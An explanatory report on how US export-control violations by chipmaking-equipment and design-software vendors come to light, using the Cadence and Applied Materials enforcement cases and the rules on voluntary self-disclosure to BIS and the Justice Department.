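# How export violations by chip toolmakers and design-software vendors come to light

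## What counts as an export violation by a toolmaker or design-software vendor, and who could notice it?

Chip production depends on machines and software from a few suppliers. Toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron build the equipment that turns silicon wafers into chips. Vendors of electronic design automation (EDA), chiefly Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, sell the software and hardware engineers use to design chips and test them before production. For national security reasons, the United States restricts what these companies may send to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the restrictions. The simplest violation is a delivery made without a required BIS licence.

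### When a sale needs a licence

The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover every item inside the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. An American machine therefore stays under the EAR when it moves from South Korea to China. The regulations call a shipment from one foreign country to another a reexport.

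A machine built abroad can fall under the EAR too. If controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, the rules apply to a sale to China. For some advanced chip tools the threshold is zero, so one controlled American chip inside can make the whole machine subject to the rules, barring certain exclusions. The "foreign direct product" rules can also cover a tool if its maker used specified American technology or software, or built it in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology.

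Allied governments handle part of this work. For one class of lithography equipment, the zero threshold does not apply if the country shipping the machine also controls its export. Japan added such equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. The Dutch or Japanese government, rather than the US government, may therefore be responsible for pursuing an improper sale by ASML or Tokyo Electron.

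Many items covered by the EAR need no licence for most customers. Between 2016 and 2020 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, and Applied lawfully exported most of them without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. On 18 December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. From that day, sellers had to apply for and receive a licence before sending SMIC any item under the EAR, however ordinary.

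The list covers only the companies it names, so lawful sales can look like violations. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. Applied Materials kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that were not on the list, and none of the 56 charges against the company concerns those shipments. An observer who sees a new American tool in an unlisted affiliate's factory has not necessarily found a violation.

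BIS can also act more quickly than through the list by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that certain items need a licence if they go to certain customers or places. Ignoring the letter is a violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024). Applied Materials received a letter about SMIC in September 2020, almost three months before SMIC was listed.

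Such letters can close a whole market and later reopen it, so an unlicensed sale of the same design software to the same Chinese customer could be lawful in April 2025, a violation in June and lawful again in July. BIS wrote to the main EDA vendors that May. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) described one letter as covering two categories of design software and technology whenever a party to the deal was in China. Synopsys (2025) announced that its letter had arrived on 29 May, and reported on 2 July that BIS had rescinded the restrictions. Siemens dated its own letter to 23 May and confirmed that Chinese customers had their access back (Hemmelgarn, 2025).

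BIS sends these letters to companies, and the public often learns of them second-hand. *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard in April 2026, cited two unnamed people who said BIS had stopped certain deliveries to two factories of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. The sources believed that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA had received letters, but none of the three responded immediately to Reuters. One of the two factories does not appear on Hua Hong's website. Even someone who saw every shipment leave a toolmaker could not tell which ones broke the rules without knowing what BIS had written to that toolmaker, and when.

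### Four kinds of violation and the traces they leave

**A direct sale to a listed buyer** leaves the most evidence in government hands. An exporter who ships goods from the United States must usually file a record called Electronic Export Information. According to *The Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing to the Automated Export System (AES)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the record gives the names and addresses of the parties, the description, quantity and value of the goods, and the licence or the reason why none is needed. Physical shipments to China of anything on the US control list require a filing whatever their value, with a narrow exception for certain government shipments. The Census Bureau uses the filings for trade statistics, and BIS uses them for enforcement. A toolmaker that shipped a machine from California to a listed Chinese factory would therefore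 have to report the buyer's name or lie on the form. The name would also appear in the order book, the invoice and the shipping papers.

**A sale through an alias or front** gets past that check because the filing names a buyer who isn't on any list. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold for years to a "Central South CAD Center". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* treats this customer as another name for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List since 2015. The bureau did not add the alias to the list until June 2022, so comparing customer names with the list would have found no match before then.

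Clues to the customer's identity were scattered through the vendor's own files. The address in the customer database did not exist but closely resembled one on the university's campus. A salesman's expense report named both organisations. Engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate, and a credit manager remarked that the company did not appear in the commercial credit databases. Sales staff, technicians and accountants could each have noticed something without access to secret information. A bank that handled the payments would know the name on the paying account, but this would reveal little if a front company paid from its own account.

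**A reexport through a subsidiary** involves two shipments. Applied Materials partly built ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into a wafer, in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and sent them from there to SMIC. The American export filing covers the shipment to Korea, but there is no such filing for the shipment to SMIC. In its step-by-step guide to the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells reexporters and firms exporting from abroad to skip the filing steps. Korean and Chinese customs offices would have their own records, but BIS does not automatically see them.

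Applied Materials had plenty of evidence internally. SMIC's orders started production in Massachusetts. The company's compliance software blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode the block when a shipment passed an internal checklist. BIS also knew much of the background, because Applied Materials filed more than 100 licence applications for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022, some for the same type of equipment it was meanwhile shipping through Korea.

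Yet an employee who saw all of this might not have recognised a violation. The company's trade-compliance group had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and made them foreign. That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR, and BIS held that the machines had remained American. In a reexport case like this, very few of the many people who know the facts may know the law well enough to object. This route remains a concern. When the Hua Hong letters became public, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

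**Later diversion of parts or used machines** can begin with a lawful sale, after which a dealer or factory passes the item on to a barred user. The EAR forbid this even when the item never leaves China, because they also govern transfers within a country. People the vendor never meets hold most of the evidence, such as the dealer who issued the invoice, the factory that took in the machine, and the haulier who moved it. A customs office may have a record, but only if the item crossed a border.

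A request for a spare part or a technician can show a vendor that a tool is no longer where it was delivered. The vendor then risks committing a violation itself if it services the tool, because the EAR prohibit servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it, and "knowledge" includes deliberately avoiding the facts. Sometimes BIS has information before the vendor does. It sends "red flag" letters to warn a company that a customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the company had earlier sold to that customer.

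### Why a download leaves no customs record

The export filing system was built around physical goods, so a vendor that exports design software electronically does not have to file an export record. The Census Bureau wrote this into its filing rules in 2000, specifying that they do not apply to downloaded software and technology. The bureau's guide for exporters, *Exporting Software* (2010), explains that no record is required because an email or a download is not a physical good.

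The exemption covers only paperwork, so a download by a listed company is still an export and needs a licence. Even the most direct violation, a delivery to a listed buyer under its own name, can therefore happen without any entry in a customs database. Gaps in Cadence's systems allowed three listed companies, Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron, to download its software at various times between 2016 and 2021.

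The evidence for such a case is on the vendor's computers. Servers can log who downloaded which file, and a separate licensing system records who received the keys needed to run the software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security order on Cadence, the three companies never received keys for most of what they downloaded. Counting downloads would therefore overstate the harm, but it would catch violations that the key records miss.

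EDA vendors also sell large machines for testing chip designs. These travel as freight, and a shipment from the United States produces an export filing. Trade records may therefore show some of a vendor's hardware sales to a suspicious customer but none of its software sales. The vendor's and customer's own staff are best placed to notice a violation involving software.

### From violation to settlement

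A case usually has five stages. A violation occurs, an authority receives a first lead that prompts it to investigate, and investigators demand records, often by subpoena. At some point the public learns of the case. Finally, the company settles or the government brings charges. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, and in the two cases above it notified the company of proposed charges and then agreed to a settlement. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, and Cadence settled with both agencies.

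This process takes years. The last completed shipment in the Applied Materials charges was in June 2022, and the order came in 2026. In the Cadence case, the last unlicensed download was in December 2021, and the order came in 2025.

The government's first lead on a violation and the first publicity about it are different events, and confusing them distorts any account of how violations come to light. A newspaper may tell the public about an investigation that the government has been running for two years. A news report can also give the government its first lead, since BIS counts news reports among the sources it reviews, along with industry, other open sources and government data.

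A case about chips offers a useful comparison because it shows that an investigation can begin long before it makes headlines. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, is under investigation over possible violations involving Nvidia products. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said the investigation opened in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June its agents inspected Megaspeed's premises together with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, after which Justice took the lead. The departments gave their account more than a year later, in response to a week of intense public attention. They credit the first lead to their own "proactive monitoring", but they do not say what they were monitoring or what they saw, and they had an obvious interest in showing that they had acted on their own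 initiative.

The first lead may come from the company itself, an insider or government investigators. Reporters, chip analysts or legislators may also uncover a violation, and trade data may show goods going where they should not. Most leads about civilian technology end up with BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, which has field offices near the companies it watches, including one in San Jose. The Justice Department, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the main investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, also receive leads. In 2023 Justice and Commerce formed the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to pursue such cases jointly. Banks report suspicious payments to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. When the machine comes from ASML or Tokyo Electron, Dutch or Japanese officials may be the first to hear of a problem.

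## How did the Cadence and Applied Materials cases begin?

When the US government settled with Cadence in 2025 and with Applied Materials in 2026, it described at length what each company had sold and to whom, but not what prompted the investigations. The two BIS orders, the criminal charge against Cadence and the prosecutors' announcement of its guilty plea do not identify an initial lead. Readers have to infer how the cases began from when the violations started, who inside the company understood them, what BIS already had on file and when the first known subpoena arrived.

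### Who at Cadence knew about the alias

On 18 February 2015, BIS added the National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List. The university had used American components in its TianHe supercomputers, which US officials linked to simulations of nuclear explosions. According to *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that day to say that sales to the university would now need a licence.

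Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had been selling to Central South CAD Center, the university's alias, since 2002, and it carried on. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 56 unlicensed sales and loans between 30 September 2015 and 1 September 2020, worth about $45.3 million. Some 70 percent of that value was hardware that Cadence had sold or lent for testing chip designs. Most of the rest was ready-made blocks of chip design, and software sales came to only $2.6 million. (The prosecutors' announcement gives 59 exports, but the formal charge, the Department of Justice's *Information*, has "at least 56".)

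The sales staff in China knew the most about the customer. In May 2015 the head of sales there told colleagues to call it "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The following March, an employee's slides for a quarterly sales review listed the university among four Chinese supercomputing centres that the United States had "embargoed". In August 2016 a salesman asked for invitation letters so that three "customers from CSCC" could attend a training event in Israel, and the subsidiary's letters named the university. As late as October 2019, one employee told another to recall a weekly email about customers and resend it without mentioning the People's Liberation Army. Staff who sold to the account earned commissions for meeting their quotas.

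One technician described the site as a "military based campus", and another explained that the people there had no email or internet access because of strict military rules.

Executives who ran much more than the China business also knew what the customer did. In August 2016 Cadence's vice-president for the Asia Pacific region complained to a senior vice-president that the company was losing business because it had stopped shipping new hardware to the customer over an unpaid bill. He described the customer as the chip designer for TianHe. In June 2017 he made the same point to a senior vice-president, who replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up." BIS had listed the university because of TianHe, so both men could have seen the problem without knowing about an alias if they had read the reason for the listing. After the August 2016 exchange, the subsidiary sold the customer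 more than $43 million of goods, and the regional vice-president personally approved two of the deals.

Employees in China hid the destination of the goods from export compliance staff or did not tell them about it. In January 2019 Cadence asked the customer for a letter confirming that its purchases involved no prohibited user or use. This check relied on the word of the party with the best reason to lie. Finance staff had noticed that the customer had almost no public presence, but they treated this as a credit problem and never reported it as an export problem.

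Cadence admitted both agencies' charges, which describe this knowledge differently. BIS charged that the subsidiary had "reason to know" about the alias, a standard that a company can meet by ignoring obvious facts. Prosecutors charged a conspiracy, which requires that the people involved knew what they were doing.

### Cadence found the problem before the subpoena came

The first known discovery happened inside Cadence. In 2020 BIS changed its rule on sales to military users, and Cadence's lawyers in the United States responded by checking customers more closely. In September they found the warning signs about Central South CAD Center, blocked exports to it and began ending the relationship. The signs had been in Cadence's files for at least five years before a rule change unrelated to this customer led the lawyers to them.

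Cadence then agreed to let the customer hand its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for TianHe. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence first confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity from the university. Yet some of the customer's contacts already used Phytium email addresses, and a Cadence manager wrote that the two were "the same customer". The company's deputy general counsel, who drafted the letters of assignment, remarked in November 2020 that everyone knew the two were related. Between about 11 November 2020 and 1 February 2021, Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium that it had earlier exported illegally, which BIS counted as a new violation.

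In February 2021, five months after the lawyers' discovery, BIS sent Cadence a subpoena for records of its business with customers in China. According to the law firm Fenwick's *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, which quotes the plea papers, Cadence began its internal investigation after receiving the subpoena.

That order of events explains why Cadence got no credit for coming forward. Prosecutors listed its failure to disclose the misconduct voluntarily to the Justice Department's National Security Division among their reasons for the terms of the plea. The plea agreement did cut the criminal fine by 20 percent, from about $90.6 million to $72.5 million, because Cadence cooperated and fixed the problem. But the company received only partial credit for cooperation because it had not volunteered relevant communications or offered certain employees in China for interview. A prompt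 report in September 2020 might have saved it a good deal more.

It seems unlikely that Cadence told BIS anything during those five months without telling the Justice Department. BIS mentions no disclosure in its order, and a company that had already reported itself would probably not have waited for a subpoena before investigating.

Violations continued after the subpoena. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March 2021, eight days before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List. Court papers attribute the cutoff to an internal compliance review, which the subpoena may well have prompted, though nobody involved has confirmed it. Huawei kept downloading Cadence software until 14 April. SMIC's unlicensed downloads began on 28 April, more than two months after the subpoena, and continued until mid-December.

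BIS may therefore have needed two leads for one settlement. The downloads left no customs record, so BIS most likely learned of them from the company during an investigation that had started with something else. If that inference is right, the original lead, whatever it was, led to only some of the charges.

On 2 November 2021, BIS wrote to Cadence that Central South CAD Center might be a front for the university, and in June 2022 it added the name to the Entity List. The Justice Department sent its own subpoena in November 2023. Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025, and its payments to the two agencies totaled more than $140 million.

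### What might have led BIS to Cadence

Phytium looks like the most plausible starting point for the Cadence case. Public reports had connected it with TianHe by 2020. BIS listed the company in April 2021, so officials were probably preparing the listing when the subpoena went to Cadence two months earlier. Phytium designs chips but does not manufacture them, and an official who wondered how it designed them would soon have looked at the American vendors of design software. This account is inferred from the timing, and no official has described such a sequence.

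In a well-known article in April 2021, *The Washington Post* reported that Phytium had used American design software to create chips for a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight. BIS cites the article in its order, but it cannot have been the first lead because it came out about two months after the subpoena. The reporters' enquiries before publication might have reached officials, though.

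BIS may also have had a clue to the alias in its own records. In June 2019 it added two addresses on Deya Road in Changsha to the university's entry on the Entity List. Cadence's database listed a false address for Central South CAD Center on "Beiya Road" in the same city. If Cadence used that address in export filings for hardware it shipped from the United States, BIS had both of the similar street names for more than a year before the sales stopped.

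The letter of November 2021 is some evidence against this explanation. If BIS had recognised the alias when it issued the subpoena, it had good reason to warn Cadence then, and perhaps other suppliers, but it waited nine months. The dates are consistent with investigators learning the name only from the papers that Cadence handed over, but also with their knowing it all along and keeping quiet to protect the investigation.

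An insider could also have started the case. The Justice Department notes in the plea agreement that it obtained some of the facts from third parties and then described them to Cadence. Those third parties could include a former employee, who might have hoped for a reward, but they could just as well be a bank or another supplier. Prosecutors gathered this evidence during their own investigation, so the third parties may have had nothing to do with how BIS's investigation began. The absence of a named informant proves little, since agencies have good reason to keep informants' names out of court papers.

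### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

Cadence employees disguised a customer's identity. The Applied Materials case involved a dispute over whether the machines were American, though the customer's identity was never in doubt.

The plan began before any restriction on SMIC. In spring 2020, Applied's trade-compliance department, the Global Trade Group, started to discuss a "dual-build" process for ion implanters, in case the government restricted sales to customers with military links. Until then, Applied had built the main modules of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to China. Under the new process, Applied would send half-built modules and the remaining parts from Gloucester to its South Korean subsidiary, which would finish and test the modules before they went on to China.

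According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Applied made its last unlicensed direct shipment to SMIC on 21 September 2020. Four days later, BIS sent the company a letter saying that such shipments now needed a licence. The next day, a manager at the subsidiary that ran the Gloucester plant told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. The Korean site had mostly refurbished used implanters, so Applied expanded both it and a contractor's premises and paid for new testing equipment.

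Applied stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. Its managers believed that foreign rivals could quickly supply most of the same equipment and that SMIC would not come back. In January 2021, with licence applications still pending, Applied's leaders assured SMIC's leaders that they would ship the Korean machines as soon as possible.

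The first attempted shipment was on 8 November 2020, and the first completed one was on 23 March 2021. BIS's schedule of violations lists 37 machines shipped from Korea to SMIC in 2021, including 11 in October, and another 17 in the first half of 2022. The last completed shipment was on 3 June 2022, and a final attempt failed on 18 July. BIS's charges covered 54 completed shipments and two attempts, with a combined value of about $126 million.

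### Why BIS still treated the machines as American

Applied's defence depended on the machines' legal origin, because the EAR apply to American products everywhere but to foreign ones only in certain cases, such as when they exceed the limit on American content. The Global Trade Group recognised that restricted American parts would remain subject to the rules if moved to another country. But it concluded that a machine became a foreign product if workers abroad had "substantially transformed" it, and that the finished implanters then stayed below the limit. The group judged whether a machine had changed enough mainly by the hours of labour that had gone into it in Korea.

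BIS rejected the first step of the argument because the group had taken its test from customs law. Applied had begun building each machine in Massachusetts after SMIC ordered it, and had sent nearly all the remaining parts from Gloucester solely to complete that order. In BIS's view, the product was therefore American from the start, and assembly and testing elsewhere did not change its origin. One module of the larger implanters was only stored in Korea until it was time to ship it to China.

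The limit on American content could not help Applied Materials either. It applies when someone builds American parts into a foreign product, and BIS reasoned that there was no foreign product here because Korean workers were adding American parts to a half-built American machine. The hours they spent on it were irrelevant, since the limit is calculated from the value of controlled content, not labour.

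BIS relied on the fact that all or nearly all of the contents of the finished modules had reached Korea from the United States. It did not decide how it would treat a machine that a toolmaker started in America and completed with a large share of parts from Korean or Japanese suppliers. An observer at a Korean port could not have told such a machine from the ones in this case, so BIS's investigators had to trace where the parts had come from to establish the violation.

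BIS treats Applied's belief that the Korean machines needed no licence as a genuine mistake, and there is evidence for that. The company put the Korean shipments through a written checklist before releasing them, and it kept applying for licences for the machines it considered American. But it had devised the Korean process with restrictions on customers like SMIC in mind, and used it only for SMIC. Implanters for every other customer still came from Gloucester, where Applied was adding capacity at the time. BIS also does not describe Applied ever asking it whether the Korean machines needed a licence, although the two were in regular contact about SMIC.

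Either way, the theory made the violations harder to discover. A company that believes it is obeying the law sees nothing to disclose, and it can show an approved checklist to any employee who worries about a shipment. Cadence's salespeople had to hide what they were doing from their compliance colleagues, but Applied's compliance department had designed the route.

### What might have led investigators to Applied Materials

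Applied disclosed in October 2022 that federal prosecutors in Massachusetts had subpoenaed it about shipments to customers in China. Over the next two years, it received more subpoenas from the prosecutors, BIS and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In November 2023 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Justice Department was criminally investigating shipments to SMIC through South Korea. The report made the Korean route public for the first time, but it cannot have been the first lead, because the government had been asking questions for at least a year. In February 2026 Applied settled with BIS for $252.5 million.

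The size of the penalty suggests that Applied Materials did not report itself before the government knew of the violations. By law, BIS could demand up to twice the value of each transaction, and $252,500,300 is exactly twice the $126,250,150 at which it valued the equipment. If Applied had come forward first, BIS would probably have reduced the penalty and mentioned the disclosure in the order, but it did neither.

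The case number in the settlement, EE/01755997/21, may also indicate when BIS began its investigation. If the last two digits stand for the year BIS opened the file, the agency was already looking into Applied by the end of 2021, many months before the company announced a subpoena, and at least 17 machines reached SMIC after the investigation had begun. This is a guess from a single number, since the settlement does not explain the numbering.

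BIS had enough information to become suspicious. From October 2020 to June 2022, Applied asked for licences to send ion implanters directly from Gloucester to SMIC, so the officials who handled the applications knew which machines SMIC wanted and that Applied was eager to supply them. The export filings, which BIS can consult, should have shown that direct shipments of implanters from Gloucester to SMIC stopped in September 2020. They should also have shown that half-built implanters and crates of parts then began going to a Korean site that had mostly repaired old machines.

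An analyst who compared the applications with the filings might have asked why the parts were going to Korea, though this is easier to see in hindsight. South Korea has some of the world's largest chip factories, so it is normal for an American toolmaker to ship implanter parts there. The filings would also have shown the parts going only as far as the Korean subsidiary, though Korean or Chinese customs data might have shown where they went next. BIS has not indicated that anyone compared the applications with the filings.

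The Applied case could also have begun in other ways. The prosecutors who sent the first known subpoena and the BIS office that will receive Applied's compliance audits are both in Massachusetts, although the company's headquarters are in California. Their location is consistent with a tip from someone at the Gloucester plant, where workers were shipping unfinished machines for only one customer. It is equally consistent with a routine review of exports from Gloucester, and officials in Massachusetts might have taken the case simply because the goods left from there. A rival toolmaker that had lost an order from SMIC would also have had a motive to ask how Applied was still delivering.

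BIS also does not explain what stopped the shipment attempted in July 2022. Applied might have reconsidered, or the government might already have contacted the company. If the government had, that contact came before the subpoena that Applied announced in October.

### How long detection took

The available dates show roughly how long each company's violations went on before the government is known to have asked about them, counting from the first violation that BIS charged. For Applied Materials, the count ends in the month it disclosed its subpoena, so its figures are upper limits.

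| | Cadence | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|
| First charged violation | 30 September 2015 | 8 November 2020 (attempt); 23 March 2021 (first completed shipment) |
| First known subpoena | February 2021 | Disclosed October 2022 |
| Time from first violation to first known subpoena | About 5 years and 4 months | Just under 2 years from the attempt; about 19 months from the first completed shipment |
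| Last charged sale or completed shipment by the main route | 1 September 2020 | 3 June 2022 |
| Settlement with BIS | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Time from first known subpoena to settlement | About 4 years and 5 months | About 3 years and 4 months |

The subpoena date is a stand-in for the date of the first lead, which must have come earlier because investigators need a reason to send a subpoena. They may also spend months on quiet enquiries first. The true time to detection is therefore shorter than the table suggests, but nobody outside the government can calculate by how much. The starting date in the Cadence case is also uncertain. Prosecutors date the conspiracy from February 2015, when BIS listed the university, and using that date would lengthen the interval to six years.

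Two cases are too few to show whether an alias hides a violation for longer than a foreign subsidiary does, and these two also differed in other ways. Applied's shipments lasted only about 15 months, and officials scrutinised its business with SMIC closely throughout, with dozens of licence applications before BIS. Cadence's customer was one of many in China and used a name that someone checking the Entity List would not have recognised.

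In both cases, the first known subpoena came too late to prevent the main deliveries. Cadence made its last sale to the university's alias five months before BIS asked for records, and it stopped because its own lawyers intervened. All 54 implanters were already at SMIC or on their way there at least four months before Applied announced that prosecutors had contacted it.

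## When do companies report their own violations?

Neither Cadence nor Applied Materials received credit for reporting its own violations, but other companies in the chip business have. A company that discovers its own export violation usually has no legal duty to tell the government. BIS instead offers smaller penalties to companies that report themselves and threatens larger ones for those that find a serious violation and don't report it.

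### How a disclosure to BIS works

BIS's *Part 764* sets out the procedure for self-reporting in section 764.5 of the EAR. A company that discovers a significant violation should notify the Office of Export Enforcement as soon as possible, normally by email. A violation is significant if it involves an aggravating factor, such as recklessness, managers who knew about the conduct, or harm to national security. This first notice can be short. It names the company and a contact person and describes in general terms what seems to have gone wrong. The office confirms when it received the notice, and the company then has 180 days to deliver a full account.

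The full account takes far more work. The company has to explain when and how each violation happened, identify everyone involved, list the goods and their values, and attach supporting papers such as invoices and shipping records. A company official certifies that it is all true, and a false statement is itself a violation. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports. The office's director can extend the deadline but may ask the company in return to pause the time limit for bringing charges. Missing the deadline is not a new violation, but the company may lose some or all of its credit for disclosing.

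Companies have reason to report quickly because a disclosure counts only if it arrives before any US agency has learned substantially the same facts from another source and begun an inquiry. If a company sends an initial notice and its full account follows on time, BIS treats everything in the account as disclosed on the date of the notice, including violations the company had not yet found. A toolmaker that discovers one unlicensed shipment can therefore secure that date with a short email and look for others afterwards.

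Because of this rule, a credited disclosure is also good evidence of how a case began. If BIS grants the credit, no agency should already have been investigating the same facts based on information from another source, so the government probably first learned of the violation from the company.

Senior management must know about the disclosure and authorise it. An engineer who reports an illegal shipment without permission is an informant, and if that report reaches BIS before the company's disclosure, the company could lose its credit for disclosing.

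A company that has made a minor error, such as an immaterial mistake in an export filing or the loss of records in a flood, can send an abbreviated account and skip the five-year review. It can combine a quarter's minor errors into one submission. BIS generally replies within 60 days with a warning letter or a letter closing the matter. If BIS suspects a more serious violation, it can demand the full account.

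The office has no such timetable for significant violations. It investigates, and it can close the case, send a warning, seek a penalty or refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution. Any of these outcomes is possible even when the company reported the violation itself.

Toolmakers have another reason to disclose. A company that knows a machine was exported illegally is not allowed to service it, but after disclosing the violation it can ask BIS for permission. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, a guide for exporters, companies that have done nothing wrong can ask too. For example, a toolmaker could report that a dealer had resold its machine to a barred factory, without admitting any wrongdoing of its own. But BIS considers its licensing policy when it decides these requests, so a toolmaker would probably struggle to get permission to service a machine for a customer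 that could not legally have bought it.

If a company uncovers a significant apparent violation and chooses not to disclose it, BIS treats that as an aggravating factor when it sets the penalty. This does not apply to a firm that never checks its Chinese customers and so finds nothing, although BIS may penalise it for recklessness or poor compliance instead. Companies must also correct earlier statements to BIS when they learn that the facts have changed, and staying silent in that situation is itself a violation. For example, a toolmaker that learns it described a customer falsely in a licence application must correct the description.

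### What the Justice Department offers

A company that may have broken the law wilfully could also be prosecuted. On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy on self-disclosure for almost all corporate crime. *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that a report made only to a regulator, such as BIS, generally does not qualify as self-disclosure, though prosecutors may count it as cooperation. An exporter that may have committed a crime therefore needs to disclose to both BIS and the Justice Department's National Security Division.

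The Justice Department promises not to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct to prosecutors, cooperates fully, and promptly fixes what went wrong, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) lists the seriousness of the offence, how far it had spread within the company, and similar past conduct as examples of such circumstances. Prosecutors may still choose not to prosecute when these circumstances are present. Either way, the company has to give up its profits from the misconduct.

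According to the National Law Review, a disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company makes it reasonably promptly and before the department knows of the misconduct or is about to learn of it. A company that reports in good faith but narrowly misses the requirements can still expect an agreement not to prosecute. The agreement lasts less than three years and requires no outside monitor, and the fine is 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range. Cadence, which did not disclose, got 20 percent off its criminal fine.

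A company may still qualify if an employee reports the violation to prosecutors first. If the employee also reported it internally, the company must disclose it as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after receiving the internal report. An earlier version of the policy, which covered only the department's Criminal Division, set only the 120-day deadline.

In a later memo, Paul, Weiss pointed out that a company may not know that an employee has gone to prosecutors, or that it needs to act to use this exception, because the government keeps informants' reports confidential. The exception is most useful to companies whose employees trust the internal channels enough to use them. Section 764.5 has no equivalent window, so a company that reports in time for the Justice Department could still be too late for BIS.

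### What disclosure is worth

BIS starts its calculation of a civil penalty by asking whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious". Under BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, an egregious case is a particularly serious one, judged mainly by wilfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct and harm to the aims of the controls. The legal maximum for each violation is the greater of a fixed sum ($364,992 in 2024) and twice the value of the transaction.

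The table applies these rules to sales of $126 million, roughly the value of Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC. It assumes each sale is large enough for the maximum penalty to be twice its value.

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed** | Up to half the value: $126m ÷ 2 = **$63m** | Up to half the legal maximum: ($126m × 2) ÷ 2 = **$126m** |
| **Not disclosed** | Up to the full value: **$126m** | Up to the legal maximum: $126m × 2 = **$252m** |

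Disclosure halves the penalty ceiling for both egregious and non-egregious violations. Persuading BIS that a case is not egregious also halves the ceiling, so a company that discloses an egregious violation faces the same ceiling as one caught in a non-egregious violation it hadn't disclosed. BIS then adjusts the amount for other factors, including cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme. Applied Materials' penalty equalled the legal maximum.

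Companies used to have much less to gain from disclosing honest mistakes. Until September 2024, the base penalty for a violation that was neither egregious nor disclosed could not exceed $250,000. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, complained that the cap applied "even if the transaction was a billion dollars" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Under that cap, 56 violations, the number BIS charged against Applied Materials, would have produced a base penalty of at most $14 million.

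Whether the current discount for disclosure is large enough depends on how likely a company thinks it is to be caught. Suppose a toolmaker discovers that it made $126 million in illegal exports by honest mistake, and it considers only the maximum penalties. It would pay $63 million if it disclosed the violation, or $126 million if it stayed silent and BIS found out. Silence would therefore cost less on average if the chance of discovery was below 50 percent. If BIS treated the case as egregious because the company stayed silent, the penalty would rise to $252 million, and silence would cost less on average only if the chance of discovery was below 25 percent.

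Actual penalties are often below the legal maximum, which makes disclosure more attractive than the maximum alone would suggest. But a company that discloses also has to stop the sales, and for a toolmaker with a large Chinese customer, the lost revenue could exceed the fine.

### Companies that disclosed

The known disclosure case closest to chipmaking equipment involves Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories. Between March 2021 and March 2022, its Shanghai subsidiary had suppliers in China deliver 884 items to SMIC's Beijing company, which was on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the goods were worth about $2.85 million and were mostly flowmeters and pressure transmitters for a new factory. They were "EAR99" items, which the EAR covers but does not put on its list of specially controlled goods.

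Exyte's staff knew who the customer was but did not realise that a delivery from a Chinese distributor to a Chinese factory could need an American licence. When the parent company learned of the transfers, it investigated and reported them to BIS. The order does not explain how the parent learned of them.

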